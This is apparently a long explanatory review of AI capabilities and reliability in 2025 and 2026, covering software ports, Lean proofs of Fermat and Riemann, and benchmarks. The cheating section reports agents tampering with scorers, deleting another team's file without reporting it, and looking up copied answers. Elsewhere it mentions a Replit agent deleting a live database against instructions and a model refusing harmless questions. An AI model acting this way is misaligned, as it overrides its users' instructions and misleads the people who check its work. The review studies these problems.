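|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | about 780,000 lines of Rust | 11 days | one engineer | about $165,000 |
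| GitHub's Copilot agent | more than 800,000 lines of Rust | about three and a half months | one main engineer, backed by a team | about $120,000 |
| OpenAI's internal product | about a million lines | five months | three engineers | not reported |

The engineer at GitHub estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a team a year or two. The Bun port was much faster than either of the other projects. Claude Fable 5 may have been a better model, but the task was also unusually well defined. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and because Bun's tests were written in a third language, they worked equally well on both versions. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, had to decide what to build as they went.

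The port can be seen as support for Cotra's suggestion that agents can complete very large projects when someone finds a good way to divide them. In this case a person designed most of the division, and Bun's files averaged only 370 lines each. METR counts work that people could easily split up as many short tasks, so the port doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5 had a time horizon of 6,000 hours, which is roughly the working time in three years of engineering.

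### From the Olympiad to Fermat's Last Theorem

Models were already strong at short mathematics problems. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 of 42 points. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. Google's systems had earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, the year before.

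Research mathematics can require months of work on one problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the change to May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and in October the company released 706 significant results at once.

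The clearest case of long independent work is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which agents wrote between 7 and 17 August. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

a^n + b^n = c^n

when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long, and an earlier version had contained a serious gap that took him a year to repair. The agents therefore didn't have to discover a proof. Their job was to formalise it, which means writing out every step in Lean so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians have used Lean since 2013, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that it spares them much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand.

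Formalising a proof is slow because papers skip steps that experts find obvious and rely on other papers that nobody has formalised. Mathematicians expected formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to do it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Anthropic reports that early attempts with Claude failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from the Columbia University group that built the platform used in the successful attempt.

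Prove2Me keeps a shared map of the statements that the agents need to prove and how they depend on each other. An agent can see which statements are still unproved, choose one, and search for results that others have already proved. Dozens of agents working this way wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. The finished proof uses 29,511 smaller theorems.

According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing one important part soon. The AI agents chose most of the work themselves and usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but on the fourth day another noticed that it depended on a theorem the agents had rated as months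 of work. On the fifth morning, their plan allowed another one to three weeks for a major part of the proof, but they finished that part the same evening.

The failed attempts resemble the failures on long tasks in 2025, when agents lost track of what they had done. The successful attempt suggests that missing records were a large part of the problem, at least for this kind of project. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping records, because Prove2Me also made checking faster and Anthropic changed other parts of the scaffold.

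### Why checking made such long proofs possible

Proofs like this one combine mathematical ability with long independent work, but in a field where a computer can check each step almost at once. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that an agent has to prove 29,511 theorems, gets each one right with probability 99.99% and can't tell when it has made a mistake. The chance that the whole proof is correct is

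0.9999^29,511 = 0.052

or about 5%. Now suppose that a much weaker agent is right only half the time, but Lean rejects every faulty proof and the agent tries again. If its attempts are independent, it needs an average of two per theorem, or about 59,000 in total, and the finished proof is correct.

The calculation assumes that every statement is true, that the agent can eventually prove it, and that the statements together prove the theorem. Planning a proof that meets these conditions is still difficult. But Lean rejects mistakes in individual steps, so they waste only computing time. In Vending-Bench, agents kept acting on a single misread email until their businesses collapsed. Most offices have no similar check to reject a bad decision before anyone acts on it.

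Lean doesn't check whether a proof is clear or useful. Anthropic notes that the proof's code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, would accept. Similarly, some software in METR's studies passed every test, but maintainers would not have merged it. Buzzard was still impressed that other people could build on the proof, but he told The Next Web that it contains nothing new about mathematics itself.

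### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis did require new mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x never strays far from a standard estimate. The error grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

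On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, and other mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running it through several checking programs. Mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier.

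A person contributed much more to this proof than to the Fermat project. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Neither project shows that agents can choose a promising approach to a famous problem and complete it without help. The agents on Fermat's Last Theorem worked largely alone but followed a known proof, and an expert directed the work on the new Riemann proof.

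Nobody yet has a version of the Riemann proof that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians value famous problems partly for the ideas needed to solve them, and they will have to find those ideas in the code. The part a program could check was finished well before the explanation, which requires judgement about what a reader needs to know.

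Williams considers two interpretations of the result. It may be a sign that AI is close to surpassing people in general. Or the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone doesn't show which is right, because a model would succeed at it in either case.

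### Computer use, clocks and household robots

Results outside mathematics and software were more mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey with data up to March, includes three tasks that people find much easier than research mathematics:

| Task | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|
| Using ordinary computer programs (OSWorld) | 66.3% | about 72% |
| Reading analog clocks (ClockBench) | 50.1% | 90.1% |
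| Real household tasks (robots) | 12% | not reported |

Computer use was no longer far behind. Agents had closed about 90% of the gap with people on OSWorld, where they scored only about 12% in its early days. This agrees with METR's 2025 finding that computer use was weak but improving quickly. Most of OSWorld's tasks take people only a few minutes, though, so a score near the human level doesn't mean an agent can do a day's office work.

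Models approached human performance more slowly at reading clocks. Even the 66.7% that Illingworth reported for September left them well behind people. As with the freelance software jobs, having answers that are easy to check was not enough by itself to close the gap, and developers have much less commercial reason to train models on clocks than on code.

Robots were furthest behind. They succeeded at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a set of simulated jobs such as moving objects, but at only 12% of real household tasks. The gap is partly due to differences between the two sets of tasks. But a simulator also lets developers easily run and score millions of attempts, while a robot in a kitchen must make each attempt in real time, among objects it may never have seen.

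AI isn't uniformly weak at physical work either. By the end of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities. They mostly drove in good weather, and people could help remotely when a car had trouble. Cars and robots use different AI systems from the ones that prove theorems, so their results are better evidence of unevenness across AI as a field than within any single model.

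The figures for computer use and robots are from March 2026 or earlier, while the Fermat and Riemann proofs came in August and November and used newer models. Comparing the older scores with the newer proofs makes AI look more uneven than it may have been at any one time.

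## 2026: how often models fail at tasks they can do

The proofs and software projects of 2026 succeeded partly because a computer rejected faulty work and the agents could try again. Many jobs have no such check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that in many settings the ability to succeed every time matters most.

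In 2024, the benchmark tau-bench introduced a measure for agents called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The agent plays a customer service worker, for example at an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes a database, such as by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. An airline would not want an agent that granted the same refund request three times and refused it twice under the same policy.

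Researchers still use tau-bench, but Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the scoring key or ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the other 26. Agents were much more accurate on these, and their confidence matched their results better, because a wrong key makes an agent that did the job correctly look overconfident. Their consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain why repeated attempts gave different results.

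### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University define reliability in four parts, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes and faults. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

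The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model attempted each of the 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA research questions five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of dates and other data, and made tools fail at random about 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

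To measure consistency of outcome, they took the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, p, and calculated

(2p − 1)²

then averaged this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four succeed and only 0.04 if three do. In the first version of the paper, a mistake in the formula gave every mixed result a score of zero. Several readers noticed this, and the final version corrects it.

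An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while an agent that completed 74.6% scored 0.83. Pass^k would separate these two agents much more clearly, because repeated failure doesn't raise the score.

The agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but carried them out in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they had more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool crashes and timeouts well but had more trouble with changes of wording that didn't affect the meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

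Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate. Their ability to tell which tasks they had got wrong generally improved on tau-bench, but not on GAIA. An agent can have the first ability without the second. If it succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence is right on average, but its user doesn't know which results to check.

Newer models also broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average is a poor measure of the danger. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

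### Whether reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Their overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The tracker's least and most reliable agents show where the gains came from:

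| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in reliability, and much of that follows automatically from higher accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent always reported 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 17% to 75% would raise its score from 0.33 to 0.79, even though its confidence would still not indicate which tasks it was likely to fail.

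However, comparing the overall score with accuracy makes the lag look larger than it is. Robustness was already close to its maximum, so the overall score had less room to rise. The most reliable agent failed 70% fewer tasks than the least reliable one, and the gap between its overall score and a perfect 1 was 58% smaller. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable.

The evidence is strongest for consistency, where the shortfall was only 36% smaller. Even this comparison slightly understates the better agent's advantage, because the weaker agent's consistency score includes credit for tasks it failed on every attempt. Measuring pass^k for the same models over two years would give a clearer answer.

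In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why they might be wrong. If accuracy became high enough, the remaining failures might not matter, even if nobody could predict them. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for important unsupervised work, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

Reliability can also improve fast even when it improves more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a judgement that their data can't confirm or refute.

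They chose their measures before running the experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked them to support their view. But they used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each. The large effect of memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason to repeat the tests with better scaffolds and newer models.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests newer models without a scaffold. Kelly and colleagues gave each model single questions with no tools, so failures can't come from a long task or a badly designed agent. They cite one close predecessor, Allcock's ObviousBench, which appeared in July and also tests whether models get simple things right repeatedly.

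The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants that test the same skill. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another family, one question asks for the colours of certain letters on a neon sign, and a variant asks the same kind of question about words on a whiteboard. The variants can have different answers, so a model can't pass by giving the same answer each time.

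Each of the 18 models attempted every question six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that four attempts at each question in a family, 16 in all, are correct:

family pass^4 = ∏ C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

The product runs over the four questions, c_j is the number of correct attempts at question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from n. If a model gets three of the questions right on all six attempts and the fourth right on five, the family scores 5/15, or 33%. The score falls to 7% with four correct attempts at the fourth question, and to zero with three or fewer.

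The last column below shows what each model would score if it had the same chance of error on every attempt, whatever the question:

| | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
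| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models averaged about 97% on a single attempt and 85.8% on all 16. Independent errors at 97% would give

0.97^16 = 0.61

or 61%, so the models' errors must cluster on particular questions. If a model keeps failing the same question, it spoils one family, whereas the same number of errors spread evenly would spoil many.

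Failures cluster mostly on single questions rather than whole families. On average, the top five models answered 95.5% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, the models would get all 16 attempts right in 83% of families (0.955^4), which is close to the actual 85.8%. Failing one question about coloured letters is therefore only a weak sign that a model will fail another.

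Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures, because the models got at least one answer right in nearly every family of pictures. This overstates what the models can do. A model that always solves three pictures in a family and never solves the fourth counts as having the ability, even though asking it about the fourth again won't help.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to fail around 11 of the 544 questions almost every time and to get the rest right almost every time. It got 97.8% of questions right on one attempt and 97.9% right at least once in four, so extra attempts hardly helped. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model never got right in six attempts. The other half came from unreliability, meaning questions a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

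Different models often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The models failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. The researchers had checked that the variant was clear, but they had tested only the original questions on people, so nobody knows whether people would also find the variant harder.

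Some failures came from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score on all 16 attempts from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Pictures and the limits of extra reasoning

Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31%, and miscounting objects, at 23%. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so the error rate on those questions was at least about twice the rate on text-only questions.

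In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, caused errors in 16%. In 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle in which the researchers had changed an important detail. An AI judge assigned these causes, so the figures are approximate, but a second judge chose the same main cause 84% of the time.

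Extra reasoning helped far more with text than with pictures. These are Gemini 4 Carbon's scores for getting all 16 attempts right:

| | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Looking at pictures | 66.8% | 69.9% |

With little reasoning, Carbon did better on pictures than on mathematics. It did much better on mathematics than on pictures only when it reasoned for longer. At least in this model, some of the unevenness comes from the reasoning, which lets the model correct a slip in a calculation but not recover a detail it missed in a picture.

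The pattern was similar across the 18 models. More effort raised the average score by 29.7 points for logical deduction and by 1.9 points for counting objects. GPT-6.2 Astra was a partial exception. More effort raised its picture score from 83.7% to 90.2%, but its mathematics score rose much more, from 57.2% to 98.3%.

Some models gained nothing overall from higher reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest setting, a difference within the margin of error, though it wrote more than 12 times as many tokens at the highest setting. The results for agents are also mixed. Albayaydh and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

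### Easy questions that people get wrong

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, so models probably get ordinary easy questions wrong much less often than these.

The results still have some value despite this selection. The researchers had finished collecting questions before 16 of the 18 models came out, so they couldn't have chosen them to target those models' weaknesses. But earlier models from the same three companies had failed these questions, and models tend to have trouble with the same things. A fairer estimate would need easy questions that nobody had first tried on a model.

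The human baseline is a more serious obstacle to concluding that models are less reliable than people. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that on a single attempt. People's errors included adding or leaving out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. No one had a calculator or answered the same question twice. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time.

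People's errors are probably not independent either, and the researchers didn't test anyone repeatedly on a whole family. The exam can therefore show that models differ greatly in reliability and have particular trouble with pictures, but not that they are less reliable than people overall.

Confusing questions are unlikely to have caused most of the failures. When the researchers looked only at families whose original question all four people had solved, the gap between a model's chance of getting at least one of the 16 attempts right and its chance of getting all 16 right barely changed. A few flawed questions could still affect the best models' results, because GPT-6.2 Astra's entire shortfall is equivalent to failing about ten families.

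### The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's time horizons show how reliability has changed on longer tasks, because METR calculates them for success rates of both 50% and 80%. If the two rise equally fast, the ratio between them stays the same. In METR's original paper, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, but the ratio later grew:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
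|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | just over an hour | about 10 |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon grew roughly two and a half times. The models' ability to do long tasks improved faster than their reliability on shorter ones.

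Failures on very easy tasks explain most of the large ratio for Opus 4.6. When METR recalculated the ratio without them, it fell to about four. Some of these failures may come from faults in the tasks or the scaffold.

The figures are too uncertain to show a lasting trend, because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and the confidence intervals are very wide. METR describes the long-run trends at 50% and 80% success rates as very similar, and expects the same at higher rates.

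Even if the ratio really has doubled, the 80% horizon is only one doubling behind, or a matter of months at the recent pace. Reliability of 99% or more could be much further behind.

### Cheating on agent tasks

An agent can also appear to complete a task by cheating. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements of such cheating in December 2026. It runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

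Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the result for Gemini 4 Neon, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the others:

| | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

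The models differ much more in how often they cheat than in ability. On a single attempt at Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 87.1% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 96.8%, but Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. Both come from Google, so a company's general approach to training doesn't set a single cheating rate for all its models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also found that cheating did not depend on how capable a model was. In its tests, models searched a computer system for a hidden piece of text under set rules, and AISI counted any banned shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. According to CyberScoop, the researchers blame training methods, and when a user challenged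 the models about the behaviour, they called it wrong in fewer than half of their replies.

The 12.6% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 0.8% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra come from tests with different tasks and definitions, so the drop is not good evidence of rapid progress. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble ordinary work. Its results are better evidence of differences between current models than of how often any of them would cheat in an office.

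Cheating can distort measurements of reliability too. In the Princeton tests, agents had access to a folder containing the correct GAIA answers, and many went straight to websites that had copied them. An agent that looks up the answer gets it right every time, so it seems both accurate and consistent. For the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common websites that hosted them.

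## November 2026: what agents do well and badly in AI research

AI research is a useful case for studying models' uneven abilities because a single job includes both the work they do best and the work they do worst. A researcher at an AI company writes code, watches training runs for faults, chooses which experiments to run and decides whether a result means anything. In November 2026, OpenAI and METR both published evidence about how well agents do these tasks.

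### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI studied what researchers were using agents for by sorting the agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and data sets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. In January, agents mostly wrote code. By August they were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring many training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. Several teams saw attendance fall at their office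 hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI then used another AI agent to judge, from evidence of how each task had turned out, whether it had succeeded, and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours tasks with a clear result. Agents may do worse on the vaguer requests that this method excludes.

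OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, followed on 18 November. It used an updated method and estimated how often agents succeeded without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
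| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI cautioned that better models may not explain all of the increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Researchers could have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. They could also have started giving agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

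Counting only unaided successes also leaves out a lot of useful work. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If a researcher steps in early to save time, the task no longer counts as an unaided success, even if the agent would eventually have completed it alone.

The success rate varied even more by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

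A program can measure whether serving code works and how fast it runs, so the low score is surprising if models are good at whatever a program can check. But this code has to fit a company's own machines and software, and passing a test on one machine may be a poor guide to how the code will behave on thousands. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, so the 54-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the type of work matters.

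### Complaints, and why researchers still want the agents

OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. They said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would continue to have better ideas than agents.

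The researchers also use the agents heavily. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, and the 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. These figures measure activity, not useful output, and some of the rise in spending may come from a switch to more expensive models.

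In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. That is a high price for a tool that fails at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks people give it, but a simple calculation shows why the tool can still be worth having. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to do the task after every failure, the expected time is

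c + (1 − p)T

An agent saves time when checking its work takes less than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task, the limit is about 83 minutes at a 46% success rate and 45 minutes at 25%. The calculation assumes that the person catches every failure, and it leaves out the time spent writing instructions.

Whether an agent is worth using can therefore depend on checking, which can be a large job. OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that AI companies may face a similar burden as agents produce more possible improvements to the companies' models.

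### METR's longer tasks

METR published its own update on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues had added much longer tasks to the nearly saturated earlier set, along with open-ended tasks that no program can score.

On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's estimate. However, the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

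Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A model that can finish such tasks will not always do so. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours and METR's usual slope of 0.6, a model would have about a 42% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and an 80% chance of completing one that takes a person about five and a half hours.

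METR also compared models directly with skilled people, and the models usually did as well or better on its coding and optimisation tasks. On the earlier RE-Bench, human experts with 32 hours had scored twice as high as the agents of the time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that gives some idea of how much newer models help their users. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to try to make a language model training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5.

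Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody has to work without AI and everyone does the same task, the design avoids the selection problems of METR's second developer trial. But the pilot compares two AI models rather than working with and without AI, and it covers one task with an obvious score. The speed-up might be much smaller for a researcher deciding what to study.

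### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's judgement tasks come closer to that part of the job. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review.

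A good evaluation measures something that matters, is hard for a model to cheat, and is set at a difficulty that makes the result informative. A program can check that an evaluation runs but not whether it has these qualities. METR's staff design evaluations, so they are well placed to judge, though designs that METR wouldn't use might still have been useful to someone else.

Models are improving at this task. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and with Faisal's report that no model had cleared the bar. The explanation may be that a design could meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to adopt.

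In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already included a data set of rated conceptual arguments in its tests of new Claude models, so it evidently considers this ability relevant to AI research. People can disagree about the quality of a philosophical argument for good reasons, so the gap between a model's scores and human scores partly reflects that disagreement, but the task is still a much better test of judgement than another coding problem.

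These results agree with the view that models are strongest where developers can train them on checkable answers. But they involve only a few tasks, and a rating such as "borderline" can't be put on the same scale as a 27-hour horizon. Compared with people, models are still worse at judgement than at coding, but we can't tell from these results whether their judgement is improving more slowly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study of reliability, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

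### METR's tests of Anthropic's models

METR found a similar contrast when it tested individual models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

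Those are the mistakes of someone who is good at experiments but not yet good at research. If an agent picks the wrong measure of success, it can carry out every later step correctly and still produce a useless result. The agent's later tests won't reveal the problem if they use the same measure.

METR's tests for later models cover both sides of the work. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. It also used the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These tests supplemented other evidence, including Anthropic's results on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic employee.

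In September, METR (2026) asked whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and, separately, whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. An agent with uneven abilities could speed up a research project a great deal even if it couldn't run one alone.

In the November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong speedrun performance and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

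Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about full automation with a different test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives "No" as the early answer from a new benchmark, InnovationEval.

### Is AI already speeding up Anthropic?

A few days before the Mythos 5.2 summary, METR published a much closer study of Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

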